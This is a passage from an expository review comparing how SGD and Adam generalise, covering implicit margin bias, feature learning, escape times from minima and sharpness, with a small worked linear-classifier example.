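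The explanation based on minima predicts that SGD should also generalise better than Adam on language tasks, once both have fitted the training data. Nobody can check this on a transformer that SGD has failed to fit. In Kunstner and colleagues' runs, the optimisers that did better on training loss also tended to reach a low test loss sooner, before overfitting began. When Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rates of both optimisers on an LSTM, an older type of language network, Adam's test perplexity was slightly better than SGD's (74.3 against 74.9, where lower is better). Choi and colleagues tuned more settings and reversed the ranking on *War and Peace*, also in Adam's favour. The explanation gives no reason why the task should change which optimiser generalises better.

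### Explanations without escapes

Several other explanations start from the fact that the two optimisers head for different solutions from the first step.

The simplest concerns linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate. Many boundaries then fit the training set. A classifier's margin is its smallest score on any training example, divided by the size of the weights, where a score is positive if the predicted label is correct. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the largest margin when size is measured by Euclidean length. In 2024 Zhang, Zou and Cao proved that Adam, with $\epsilon$ ignored and a suitably shrinking learning rate, tends towards the largest margin when size is measured by the largest absolute weight.

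Suppose the training set has a positive example with features $(2,1)$ and a negative one with features $(-2,-1)$. Gradient descent from zero gives weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and Adam gives equal weights. A new positive example with features $(2,-3)$ then scores $4-3=1$ with gradient descent, which is correct, and $2-3=-1$ with Adam, which is wrong. For a positive example with features $(-2,3)$, Adam is correct and gradient descent is wrong. Gradient descent does better when the stronger feature is the reliable one, and Adam does better when the weaker one is. The classifier of Wilson and colleagues that labels every new example positive is an extreme case of the first kind.

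This covers only linear models, where the loss has no barriers. Zou, Cao and colleagues studied a small convolutional network in *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (2021). Their data imitate images, with a real feature in one patch and noise in others. Starting from the same weights, gradient descent learned the feature and Adam fitted the noise. Both fit the training data, but Zou and colleagues proved that Adam's solution has a much higher test error, even with weight decay. They also proved that if the loss is convex, weight decay makes every successful optimiser reach the same solution. The gap in their model therefore needs a non-convex loss, as escape times do, but it comes from which pattern each optimiser learns first.

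*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva et al., 2025) reports the opposite ranking, with Adam generalising better. When a two-layer network was trained to separate Gaussian clusters that need a curved boundary, gradient descent learned a nearly straight one, while Adam learned more varied features and a curved boundary closer to the best possible one, and had higher test accuracy. The same held on image and text datasets with misleading shortcuts, where networks trained with SGD tend to rely on the simplest pattern that works.

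Gradient descent's preference for a few strong patterns would help on data like Zou and colleagues' and hurt on data like Vasudeva and colleagues', so it fits a test-error gap that changes sign between tasks better than escape times do. But an explanation that can predict either optimiser doing better is also easier to fit after the fact. Testing it on CIFAR-10 would require identifying in advance which kind of data CIFAR-10 is, and neither theory does that for real images.

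### Escapes, sharpness and test error together

A direct test of the escape-time argument would measure escapes, final sharpness and test error in the same training runs, with both optimisers. Neither of the two papers that make the argument did this. Zhou and colleagues only inferred an escape from a drop in accuracy. Xie and colleagues came closer by measuring test error and sharpness for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They found that Adam's minimum was sharper than SGD's, meaning that random changes to the weights raised its training loss more. But they timed escapes only on an artificial function with ten parameters.

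The sharpness measurements also omit AdamW, the most informative optimiser to include. If adaptive scaling determines which basins an optimiser leaves, AdamW should escape about as rarely and as unselectively as Adam, and end in minima about as sharp. If it ended in such sharp minima and still matched SGD's test error, sharpness would not explain the gap. If it ended in minima as flat as SGD's without escaping more often than Adam, flatness might still matter, but escapes would not explain the flatness.
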